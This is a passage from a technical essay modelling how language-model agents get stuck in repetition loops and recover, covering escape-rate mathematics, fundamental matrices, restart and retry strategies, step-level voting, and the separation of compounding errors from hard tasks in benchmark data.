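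The curve changes shape if the entry rate grows during the run. This is plausible for agents, because the context usually gets longer with each step, and Google's *Pokémon* agent tended to repeat old actions once its context had grown very long. Suppose the entry rate is 0.004% multiplied by the step number, so that it reaches 0.2% at step 50 and 0.8% at step 200:

| Length of run | Success, constant entry rate of 0.2% | Success, rising entry rate |
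|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 82% | 82% |
| 200 steps | 67% | 45% |
| 400 steps | 45% | 4% |

Success rates on 100-step runs alone would not distinguish these agents. Fitting an exponential to the second agent's result at 100 steps would overstate its success rate at 400 steps more than tenfold. Benchmark tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes such hazards harder to estimate from benchmark results than this example suggests.

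### Loops that outlast the run

If an agent has a 2% chance of escaping its loop at each step and 50 steps left, the probability that it stays in the loop until the end of the run is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

An agent that leaves a loop can still fail if too few steps remain to finish the task. If it still needs 30 steps of useful work, it has to leave within the first 20, and it has only a 33% chance of doing so. The other two-thirds of stuck runs fail, just as they would if the loop were permanent.

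If loops are equally likely to start at any point in a run of n steps, the share that last until the end is about

(1 − (1 − r)^n)/(nr).

At an escape rate of 2%, this is 43% for runs of 100 steps and 5% for runs of 1,000.

A slow escape does even less good when a loop can cause permanent damage, such as a deleted file or a duplicate payment. Take the three-state model of Wang and colleagues with illustrative rates. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a probability r of recovering and a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, about 11% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. Raising r to 2% increases this share to only about 20%, because a contaminated run is still more likely to fail than to recover. The share is 44% when r is 10%, and 64% when r is 25%.

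All these calculations assume that the escape rate stays the same however long the agent has been stuck. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It reports that a step off the usual path to a solution raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step is also off the path. With constant rates, the effect would shrink to about 5 points after two steps and 1 point after three. But the paper describes runs that drift further from the path and become less likely to recover as they do, which requires an escape rate that falls over time.

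### When a loop can last forever

Self-reinforcement can make an escape rate fall as a loop continues. Let pⱼ be the chance that the agent leaves the loop after its j-th repeat. The chance that the loop is still going after m repeats is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

Suppose pⱼ is 1/(j + 1)², so the agent leaves the loop with probability 1/4 after the first repeat, 1/9 after the second and 1/16 after the third. Most of the factors in the product cancel, and the probability that the agent is still in the loop after m repeats is (m + 2)/(2(m + 1)). This is 75% after one repeat, 55% after ten, and never falls below 50%. Half of these loops last forever, even though the agent has a chance of leaving after every repeat.

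Now suppose the chance of leaving the loop falls more slowly, as 1/(j + 1). The chance that the loop is still going after m repeats is (1/2)(2/3)…(m/(m + 1)) = 1/(m + 1), which approaches zero, so every loop ends. But the expected number of repeats is infinite, because it is the sum of these chances over m = 0, 1, 2, …, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Half of these loops end after one repeat, while one in 100 is still going after 99 and one in 1,000 after 999. The average loop length in a set of recorded runs would therefore keep rising as the runs got longer.

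The general condition is that a loop can last forever only if the escape chances p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … add up to a finite number. (This assumes that no single pⱼ equals one, since the agent would then be certain to leave.) Two short arguments show why:

- If the sum is infinite, every loop ends. Since 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the chance of surviving m repeats is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₘ)), which approaches zero.
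- If the sum is finite, some loops never end. After enough repeats, all the remaining escape chances add up to less than one half. The chance of leaving at any of those points can't exceed their sum, so an agent that gets this far has at least an even chance of staying forever. It gets this far with a probability above zero.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves this condition for text loops under ordinary random sampling. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same mathematics to study whether a model's output must end. The output always ends if the chance of stopping at step t is 1/(t + 1), but it continues forever about 30% of the time if the chance is 1/(eᵗ + 1), which falls much faster.

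Probability theorists have found similar behaviour in walks on networks, where each crossing of a link makes the walker more likely to use it again. *Attracting edge and strongly edge reinforced walks* covers a broad class of rules in which a link's attraction grows so fast that the reciprocals of its successive values have a finite sum. Under these rules, the walker eventually goes back and forth over a single link forever.

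The condition also applies to entering a permanent state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) argues that a learning agent that is never reset will inevitably enter an irreversible state unless it can avoid the risk completely. This is true if the risk is constant, but if the risk at step t were 1/(t + 1)², half of such agents would never enter the state.

### Whether real models meet the condition

A transformer, the standard type of language model, does not meet the condition if it samples from all its tokens. Du and colleagues prove that its internal values stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, so the probability of ending the text never falls below some positive minimum. The same argument applies to every other token, so the escape chances also have a positive minimum. Their sum is therefore infinite, and the loop must end.

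Measurements fit this result. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) compared the scores GPT-2 and Pythia gave the repeated token during repetition loops with their scores for the best alternative. The gap grew as the loop continued and then levelled off. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some of their parts removed, also found that the probabilities of repeated tokens quickly level off.

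If the gap is Δ and the temperature is T, the chance of leaving the loop at a given token is roughly e^(−Δ/T). One escape is expected in N tokens when N × e^(−Δ/T) is about one, which requires a temperature of about Δ/ln N. With a gap of 10, this is 1.45 for an output of 1,000 tokens and 0.87 for 100,000. A longer output can therefore escape at a lower temperature, as Farid reports. Larger models needed higher temperatures to leave the same kind of loop.

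The minimum escape chance can be so small that it makes no practical difference. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times in the contexts of 11 models. By the end, the median odds of continuing the repetition were above 600 to 1 per token in ten of the models and above 4 million to 1 in two of them. A loop with odds of 4 million to 1 is not absorbing in theory, but almost no real output would be long enough for the model to leave it. Low temperatures have a similar effect. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* examines a small model in which a temperature of 0.2 made movement between contexts too slow for the model to reach its long-run distribution.

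Top-p sampling can reduce the chances of escape to exactly zero, which makes their sum finite. Chen and Wang found that with a cut-off of 0.9, 71% to 100% of the test passages had no chance of escape during the last ten repetitions, compared with none under full sampling.

A repetition penalty can let the model leave a loop, but only if it is large enough to offset the high probability the model gives the repeated token. At a cut-off of 0.9, the repeated token is certain to be chosen again once its probability reaches 0.9. Subtracting 1 from the token's score raises that threshold to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. If the token's probability before the penalty is above the new threshold, the loop continues. A penalty that keeps growing with each repeat eventually ends the loop, provided that tokens not yet used keep some minimum share of the probability.

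DRY, a repetition penalty popular in software for running models locally, grows with the length of the repeated passage. But it restarts its count at every newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so it stays small in lists, dialogue and data records. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that continued despite DRY, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without one of these marks. When they added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to 0 in 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

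The evidence on repeated tool calls is much more limited. In Gumaan's tests on small models, a third identical failure raised the probability of the failed call much less than a second one did. The effect may be starting to level off, but three failures are too few to tell. The result also covers only the text of the call. A new observation can change an agent's chance of escaping the loop at any step, so the proofs about text loops do not establish how agent loops behave.

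### The fundamental matrix

When the escape rate is constant, a standard method gives the average time an agent spends in each state. Suppose a working agent can also finish, with probability f at each step. The matrix Q contains only the transition probabilities among the two unfinished states, working and stuck. Its first row, for a working agent, is (1 − a − f, a), and its second, for a stuck agent, is (r, 1 − r).

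The entries of Q^k give the chance that an agent is in each unfinished state after k steps. Adding these chances over all k gives the expected number of steps in each state. Just as 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q) for a number between 0 and 1, the matrix sum is

N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)^−1,

where I is the identity matrix. N is the fundamental matrix of the chain. With a = 0.5%, r = 2% and f = 1%, it is:

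| Starting state | Expected steps working | Expected steps stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1/f = 100 | a/(rf) = 25 |
| Stuck | 1/f = 100 | (a + f)/(rf) = 75 |

A run takes 125 steps on average, 25 of them wasted in loops. The average length is (1/f)(1 + a/r), where 1/f is the average number of steps outside loops, a is the rate of entering loops, and r is the rate of escaping them. Halving the entry rate therefore saves the same number of steps as doubling the escape rate.

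If r is zero, some of these entries become infinite and the inverse does not exist. "Stuck" is then an absorbing state, like "finished". The agent finishes with probability f/(a + f), which is two-thirds in this example, and otherwise gets stuck permanently.

The matrix also gives the chance of finishing within d steps. If u lists the chance of finishing in one step from each unfinished state, the answer is the entry for the starting state in (I − Q^d)Nu:

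| Steps allowed | Finished, no loops | Finished, 2% escape rate | Finished, no escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 57% | 52% |
| 500 | 99% | 98% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Over 100 steps, an escape rate of 2% is only slightly better than none. Over 500 steps, an agent with that escape rate finishes almost every task, while one that never escapes a loop fails a third of them.

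These results depend on the escape rate staying constant. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption about a system in which a language model writes code and a program tries to prove it correct. The work passes through four stages, and every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, however many have failed. Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or about 13 if δ is 0.3. More than 90,000 simulated runs agreed closely with the formula. But the simulation uses the same δ for every attempt, so this agreement supports the arithmetic without showing that a real model is as likely to succeed on its tenth attempt as on its first. If the chance of success fell to δ/(j + 1) after j failures, the expected number of attempts would be infinite.

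### Fitting a chain to recorded runs

TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, estimates Q from records of agent runs and uses the fundamental matrix to predict success. A developer can use the fitted chain to estimate how a larger step budget or a better response to one kind of error would change the success rate, without rerunning the benchmark.

The method uses a memory test to check whether the previous state matters and a timing test to compare predicted and observed times to success. In 15 simulated sets of runs where the previous state did matter, the memory test rejected all 15 and the timing test rejected none. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed even if it is wrong about how they move between states.

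The main validation fitted chains to simulated runs from seven agent designs and tested the chains' predictions on held-out runs. The predicted success rate was within 5.3 percentage points of the actual rate at every step budget up to 50. But an absorbing chain had generated those runs, so the test shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like a chain.

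Self-reinforcing loops are a hard case for this kind of model. Suppose the chance of leaving after the j-th repeat is 1/(j + 1)², and the records follow each loop for up to 50 repeats. A chain with a single "stuck" state pools all the repeats and estimates an escape rate of about 1.8%:

| Repeats | Still looping, fitted chain | Still looping, true process |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 51% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 50% |

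The error is moderate within the recorded range but very large beyond it, where a developer would most want a prediction.

Adding one to every count can also make a permanent loop look temporary. If the records contain 500 steps that stay in a loop and none that leave it, a chain with six unfinished states still gives the agent a 1.4% chance of leaving at each step, so the loop appears to last about 73 steps on average.

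In a first-order chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, so they are the same after a second repeat as after a tenth if both have the same label. The Markov model in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) also keeps its transition probabilities fixed as a loop continues.

The remedy is to give each repeat its own state: first, second and so on, up to "tenth or later". Each state can then have its own escape rate, and the fundamental matrix works as before. This needs many more recorded loops, because only the longest loops reach the later states. The last state still assumes a constant escape rate, so the chain can't show whether the rate would keep falling after the tenth repeat.

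## When retrying or starting afresh gets an agent out

Extra attempts quickly raise the chance of success if they fail independently. An agent that fails 30% of its attempts will fail five independent attempts in a row only 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. (This assumes that something outside the agent, such as a set of tests, can recognise a successful attempt.)

Now suppose that the first failure leaves the agent permanently stuck one time in ten. The chance that all five attempts fail is then

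0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^4) = 3.2%,

about 13 times as high. More retries barely help, because 3% of runs get stuck after the first attempt and no number of retries can rescue them. If every failure carries the same risk, the limit rises to 4.1%.

### Yang's model of retries

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that retries while its failed attempts are still in the context. Within each attempt at a task of T steps, the independent-error formula applies, but the error rate per step rises from ε₀ on the first attempt to ε₁ on all later ones. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and each later attempt with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The agent fails K times only if the first attempt and all K − 1 later ones fail, so its chance of success within K attempts is

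1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

In this model, retries become less useful after a failure, but the agent is permanently stuck only if p₁ is zero.

Yang applies the formula to Verdent, a commercial coding agent. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives a success rate of 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate within three would be 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Yang's formula gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%. Assuming eight steps per task, the error rate per step then rises from 3.4% to 23.9% after a failure, about a sevenfold increase.

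### Why the close fit proves little

Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2% figure, so the formula was bound to reproduce it. The formula would have fitted any other success rate between 76.1% and 100% equally well.

The same two figures can arise without any contamination. Suppose the agent always solves 73% of the tasks and has an 11.3% chance of solving each of the others on each independent attempt. It then solves 76.1% of all tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. The chance of failing K times is 0.2695 × 0.887^K under this explanation and 0.239 × 0.887^(K−1) under Yang's. These are equal for every K, so we cannot tell the two explanations apart by comparing success rates at different numbers of attempts.

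If contamination causes the shortfall, clearing the context before each retry should raise success within three attempts from 81.2% to 98.6%, but it would make no difference if some tasks are simply hard. Verdent states that the agent had up to three consecutive attempts at each issue, but not whether failed attempts stayed in the context.

Yang also reports results for two agents whose retries did start afresh:

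| Agent | Success on one attempt | Success within five | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

These agents fell even further short of the prediction, although their context contained no failed attempts. Yang attributes this to differences in task difficulty and treats it as a separate problem. But the contamination formula also fits these agents, with p₁ at 6.8% for USEagent and 6.5% for OpenHands, so it would indicate severe contamination where there was none.

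Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, starting afresh each time. The agent succeeded in 68% of runs, solving 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. If every task had had the same 68% chance of success, the agent would have solved only about seven tasks in all eight runs and would almost certainly have solved every task at least once.

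Contamination may still lower success on retries. The experiments that put wrong answers into a model's context are better evidence of this than Verdent's success rates.

### What has to change between attempts

Yang advises clearing the context before every retry and calls this "always beneficial". That follows from the assumption in Yang's model that each clean attempt succeeds with probability p₀, whatever happened before. The assumption fails with greedy decoding. Gumaan's tests used greedy decoding, and restoring the original context produced the same failed call again.

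Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, found the same effect in small neural networks that solve puzzles such as sudoku. The networks, which are not language models, repeatedly revise two internal states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate reasoning. This process is deterministic, so a plain restart repeated the failed run. Up to 16 restarts, each with a random starting answer, recovered 88% of the failed sudokus.

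The result also depended on which state was randomised. When the networks continued from their failed runs, they recovered 74% of the sudokus with no added randomness, 74% with a randomised reasoning state and 89% with a randomised answer. The networks seem to have largely rebuilt their reasoning from the old answer, so randomising the reasoning alone had little effect.

Restarting a language-model agent can help only if its context changes or its choices are random enough to vary between runs. A temperature above zero may not provide enough randomness. If the model still gives a wrong first action 99% probability, ten restarts have less than a 10% chance of producing even one different first action. Clearing the context leaves the environment unchanged, so a damaged file can cause the same failure again unless the harness restores it.

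### The theory of restarts

Restart theory was developed for randomised algorithms, whose running time depends partly on chance. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) describes a program that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Left alone, the program will probably never finish, but if it is restarted every second, it finishes after 100 seconds on average.

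More generally, let X be the running time of one run, and let F(t) be the chance that it finishes within t seconds. If the user stops every unfinished run after t seconds, an average of (1 − F(t))/F(t) runs fail before one succeeds. Each failed run costs t seconds, so the expected total time is

E[X | X ≤ t] + t(1 − F(t))/F(t),

where the first term is the average length of a successful run.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to use the same time limit for every run. The runs are independent, so a failed run is no reason to change the limit for the next one. If the distribution is unknown, they recommend limits that follow the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, with many short runs and occasional longer ones. If the best strategy takes M seconds on average, this one takes at most on the order of M log M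 seconds, and no strategy can guarantee a lower order of growth.

Restarting helps when a run that has already lasted a long time is less likely to finish soon than a new one. If the chance of finishing is the same at every step, restarting makes no difference. If a long run is usually close to finishing, restarting wastes work. Restarting helps with near-absorbing loops because the longer a run continues beyond its normal length, the more likely it is to be stuck.

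For example, suppose an agent has to complete 50 useful steps and has a 1% chance of entering a loop before each one. When it leaves a loop, it continues where it left off. Without restarts, the average run takes 50 + 0.5/r steps, where r is the escape rate. If the harness restarts every unfinished run after 50 steps, only runs without loops can succeed. These make up 0.99^50, or 60.5%, of runs, so the average total is 50/0.605, or about 83 steps:

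| Escape rate | Average steps, no restarts | Average steps, restart after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite | 83 |
| 1% | 100 | 83 |
| 2% | 75 | 83 |
| 10% | 55 | 83 |

A harness that detects loops immediately can do better. At an escape rate of 2%, its best policy is to restart if a loop begins within about the first 40 useful steps, and to wait if it begins later. An early restart loses little work, whereas waiting for the agent to escape takes 50 steps on average. This policy takes about 64 steps on average.

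The lengths of language-model outputs sometimes resemble the distributions for which restarts are useful. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) shows that if enough outputs have a very low chance of ending at each token, the share longer than n tokens falls only in proportion to 1/n^α, where α is a constant. With this distribution, the longer an output has been running, the less likely it is to end soon. But some outputs are long because the task requires a lot of code or a detailed explanation, and restarting would only make the model begin the same long answer again.

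### Restarting agents in practice

Restarts work well after early failures, when there is little work to lose. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that resumed after an early failure with agents that started again:

| Model | Goals completed after resuming | Goals completed after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, temperature 0.7 | 47 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
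| Mistral | 26 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| gpt-oss | 29 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

On the main model, restarting also used 22% less energy per completed goal. For Mistral, resuming after early tool failures used less energy per completed goal than restarting, because restarting did not raise success enough to make up for the extra energy it used.

Restarting is less attractive when the context contains useful work. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a model continuing its own partial reasoning beat a restart with the same total budget in all nine comparable cases, by a median of 31 percentage points. These cases came from reasoning that eventually reached a target success rate, so they were not typical of failed runs. Restarts with a larger budget matched the success rate of the continued reasoning in 9 of 13 cases, so the earlier work mostly saved time.

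Shen and colleagues measured when restarting a coding agent is worthwhile. At each step, a harness should compare two probabilities: that the current run will succeed if it continues, and that a new run will succeed within the remaining budget. To estimate the first, they reran the agent from many points in 47 failed runs, averaging 331 continuations per run.

Expected success on the tasks these runs came from rose from 44% to 57% when runs were restarted once a new run was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the current one. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered expected success by 7 points, because it also interrupted runs that would have succeeded. Restarting at the first mistake a language model identified lowered it by 3 to 8 points, depending on the model.

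These results come from calculations that assume the best policy never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Shen and colleagues also ran 240 real restarts, of which 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Hundreds of continuations per run would cost too much in normal use, so the results mainly show how valuable an accurate restart signal would be.

All 47 runs reached a point after which the agent's chance of success was below 15%, with 95% confidence. This is stronger evidence of near-absorbing failure than the lock-in points Zhao and colleagues identified, because Shen and colleagues had the agent try again from the same point. But the agent had usually misdiagnosed the bug, so most of these failures need not have involved loops.

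A signal that takes less compute is wrong more often. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* used a small model to predict failure and restarted the runs it flagged. With Qwen3.6-27B, and a setting that allowed false alarms on about a quarter of successful runs, restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The monitor stopped about 23% of all runs correctly, because they would have failed, and 16% by mistake, because they would have succeeded. Restarting solved 20.2% of the runs stopped correctly but failed on 27.5% of those stopped by mistake, for a gain of 4.6 percentage points and a loss of 4.4.

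The success rate was much higher, at 71.8%, when the researchers let the new run use the old run's code edits. The new context contained none of the old conversation, but the agent could inspect the edits and choose whether to apply them. Success improved mainly because far fewer interrupted runs lost a solution they would otherwise have reached. This method used 43.8% more tokens than running without the monitor, while restarting from scratch used 18.2% more. The researchers avoided written summaries of the old attempt because these tended to lead the new run back into the same faulty reasoning.

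*LLM4LLM* (2026) gives an example of a restart with a changed context. An agent optimising code for a graphics processor produced the same output error for three turns, then returned to solutions that took about 8 milliseconds. In a run with restarts, each new attempt received a short list of constraints learned so far and could choose a different approach. The best time fell to 1.42 milliseconds, but this is a single comparison, so the improvement could be due to luck.

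A harness can also restore a saved checkpoint instead of starting from the beginning, as *AgentRewind* (2026) does. The choice of checkpoint matters. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, studied mathematical reasoning in which a model made an early wrong assumption and never corrected it. With a 20-billion-parameter model, restarting just before the wrong assumption led to a correct answer in 17.5% of continuations, compared with 6.7% when restarting from later points where the model had tried to correct itself. More than four-fifths of continuations failed even with the mistake removed, so the problems were probably hard for the model.

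Their restart system used more randomness when it predicted a low chance of escape. It raised average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 1.5 points for a 20-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points for a 120-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the system interrupted reasoning that was nearly correct.

### Voting on single steps

A harness can also correct errors as they occur by asking for several answers at every step and choosing one by vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for each vote on a move. Each call included only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Because it included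 no record of earlier attempts, a confused answer could not affect later steps unless it won the vote.

MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently correct with probability p and all wrong votes choose the same alternative, the correct answer wins by k votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each vote has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a million-step run that takes only one vote per step would almost certainly fail. With a required lead of three votes, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance that every step is correct. The lead needed for a given level of reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

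In this two-answer case, voting helps only if p is above one half. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct decision to 23%, and a larger lead reduces it further. With more possible answers, the result also depends on whether wrong votes are spread out or concentrated. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) finds that recurring wrong answers affect the outcome of votes with a fixed budget.

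Meyerson and colleagues found that some errors were not independent. One step took 18 rounds to decide, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. To reduce such errors, MAKER discarded badly formatted answers and any answer that reached 750 tokens, since the model often went in circles in long answers. Discarding an answer is a small restart that repeats little work, because each call covers only one move. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for a step when it keeps causing the same mistake.

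MAKER had favourable conditions because the prompt supplied a correct strategy and a short description of the disks contained everything the model needed to choose the next move. Software agents often need much more of their history, as the tests of context compression showed.

If an agent instead puts its whole looping context into every call, voting can make the loop harder to leave. Suppose that context gives the repeated action a probability of 95% and one useful alternative the other 5%. A single agent leaves the loop after 20 steps on average. If copies of the agent vote and the winner needs a lead of three votes, the alternative wins once in 6,860 decisions on average. Voting makes the loop nearly absorbing because the copies, although sampled independently, all start from the context that favours repetition.

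## Telling the effect of loops from the effect of hard tasks

Contaminated retries and hard tasks explained Verdent's results equally well, and errors within a single run are ambiguous in the same way. One error may make the next more likely, which statisticians call state dependence. Or some tasks may be hard throughout, making errors common from start to finish, which they call heterogeneity. Either can produce runs with clustered errors. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because getting an agent out of a loop helps little if it can't solve the task anyway.

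### Clusters without a causal link

Suppose half of all runs err on 2% of their steps and the other half on 50%, and that errors within each run are independent. In the pooled data, the chance of an error after an error is

(0.02² + 0.5²)/(0.02 + 0.5) = 48%,

and the chance of an error after a correct step is

(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.98 + 0.5) = 18%.

An error is about 2.6 times as likely after an error as after a correct step, even though errors don't affect each other. This is because 96% of errors come from the hard half of the runs, so an error is a strong sign that the run is hard.

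Rahman and colleagues measured ratios of 11 to 14. State dependence could explain the excess over 2.6, but so could a more extreme mixture. If 8% of runs err on half their steps and the other 92% err on 1%, a step is wrong 41% of the time after an error and 3.1% of the time after a correct step. The measured rates for software tasks were 40.4% and 3.0%. Real runs are unlikely to divide so neatly, but the example shows that the ratio alone isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

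Measuring the error rate several steps after an error would help separate the two effects. In this mixture, the chance of an error is 41% whether the earlier error came one step before or ten. If an error directly affected only the next step, its influence would fade quickly. At the software rates, the chance of an error five steps later would be about 5.5%, close to the average of 4.8%. This check is imperfect because a difficult stretch in the middle of a task would also produce a cluster of errors that fades.

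### Comparing steps within a run

*Capable but Unreliable* addresses part of the problem by comparing steps within the same run. It uses data from a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times, and analyzes 515 model-task pairs with both successful and failed attempts. A tool call counts as off the usual path if most successful runs by other model families did not use that tool.

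On average, 18.1% of calls were off the path, and one such call raised the chance of another by an estimated 22.7 percentage points. The estimate uses a separate base rate for each run, so a run that strays at a constant rate cannot produce this effect. It is therefore better evidence of state dependence than a pooled ratio.

However, the base rate may change during a run. An agent that needs an unusual tool for one part of a task may call it several times in a row, and those calls would look like drift. The effect was also nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), so much of it may be harmless. Similarly, *Capable but Unreliable* reports that agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run succeeded.

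### From a half-life to a declining hazard

Another approach is to look at how success falls as tasks get longer. The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of length here because, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. METR instead uses the time a human needs for the task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated the 80% and 50% lengths at 15 and 59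 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (The paper gives 6.25%, but halving the success rate every 1.5 hours yields the lower figure.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different abilities.

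In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted value was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. These values give quite different success rates away from the 50% length:

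| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 50% length | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% length | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If the hazard really fell within each task, an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. That would count against the idea that earlier errors and loops make agents steadily less reliable.

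But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord (2025) had already warned in a footnote. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant during each task, but its half-life is 10 minutes on half the tasks of each length and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 62% on 20-minute tasks, 52% on 40-minute tasks and 47% on 80-minute tasks. The first doubling in length lowers the success rate by 13 percentage points and the last by only 4. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

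### What repeated runs can show

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks. If a Weibull curve fits the pooled data with a shape of 0.6, the true shape within each task could be any value from 0.6 upwards, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks. The hazard could therefore be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation with a constant hazard on every task, the fitted shape was 0.53.

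Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In the example with two half-lives, the chance that two runs of the same 20-minute task both succeed is 52%, the same as the chance that a single run of a 40-minute task succeeds. The chances are equal because, with a constant hazard, two 20-minute runs carry the same total risk as one 40-minute run, whether the task is easy or hard.

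If the hazard rises during a task, the second 20 minutes of a 40-minute task are riskier than the first. An agent is then as likely to complete two 20-minute tasks as one task somewhat shorter than 40 minutes. If the hazard falls, the equally likely single task is longer than 40 minutes. In general, the single task is 2^(1/k) times as long as each of the two shorter ones, so a factor below 2 points to a rising hazard and a factor above 2 to a falling one.

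Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval entirely above 2, so the data gave no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, every interval was entirely below 2:

| Model | Length factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15–1.70 |
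| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13–1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09–1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12–1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02–1.52 |

These figures use pairs of runs from different batches. Runs launched together may succeed or fail together because of a shared technical fault, and that correlation would look like a rising hazard.

Results from the newer release are less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 2 when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timing people rather than from an estimate.

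The test depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Runs of the same task must be independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks must not change with task length, and the pooled success curve must be log-logistic. Interpreting the result as a hazard within a task requires also assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one.

Without that last assumption, two explanations fit. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work, for example because errors compound. Or difficulty may grow faster than human time, so that an eight-hour task is more than eight times as hard as a one-hour task from the first minute. To separate these explanations, Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task, each a longer portion of the whole. Even if the hazard clearly rose within a task, loops might not be the cause, because the context also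 grows as the agent works. Loops could also be present if the hazard were constant, since permanent loops entered at a constant rate produce a constant hazard.

### Putting errors into the history

In their running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues chose which histories contained errors and used the same task in every condition. A difference in later accuracy must therefore come from the history rather than from the difficulty of the task.

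All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. It would have had at least a 50% chance of completing 68 turns if its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn.

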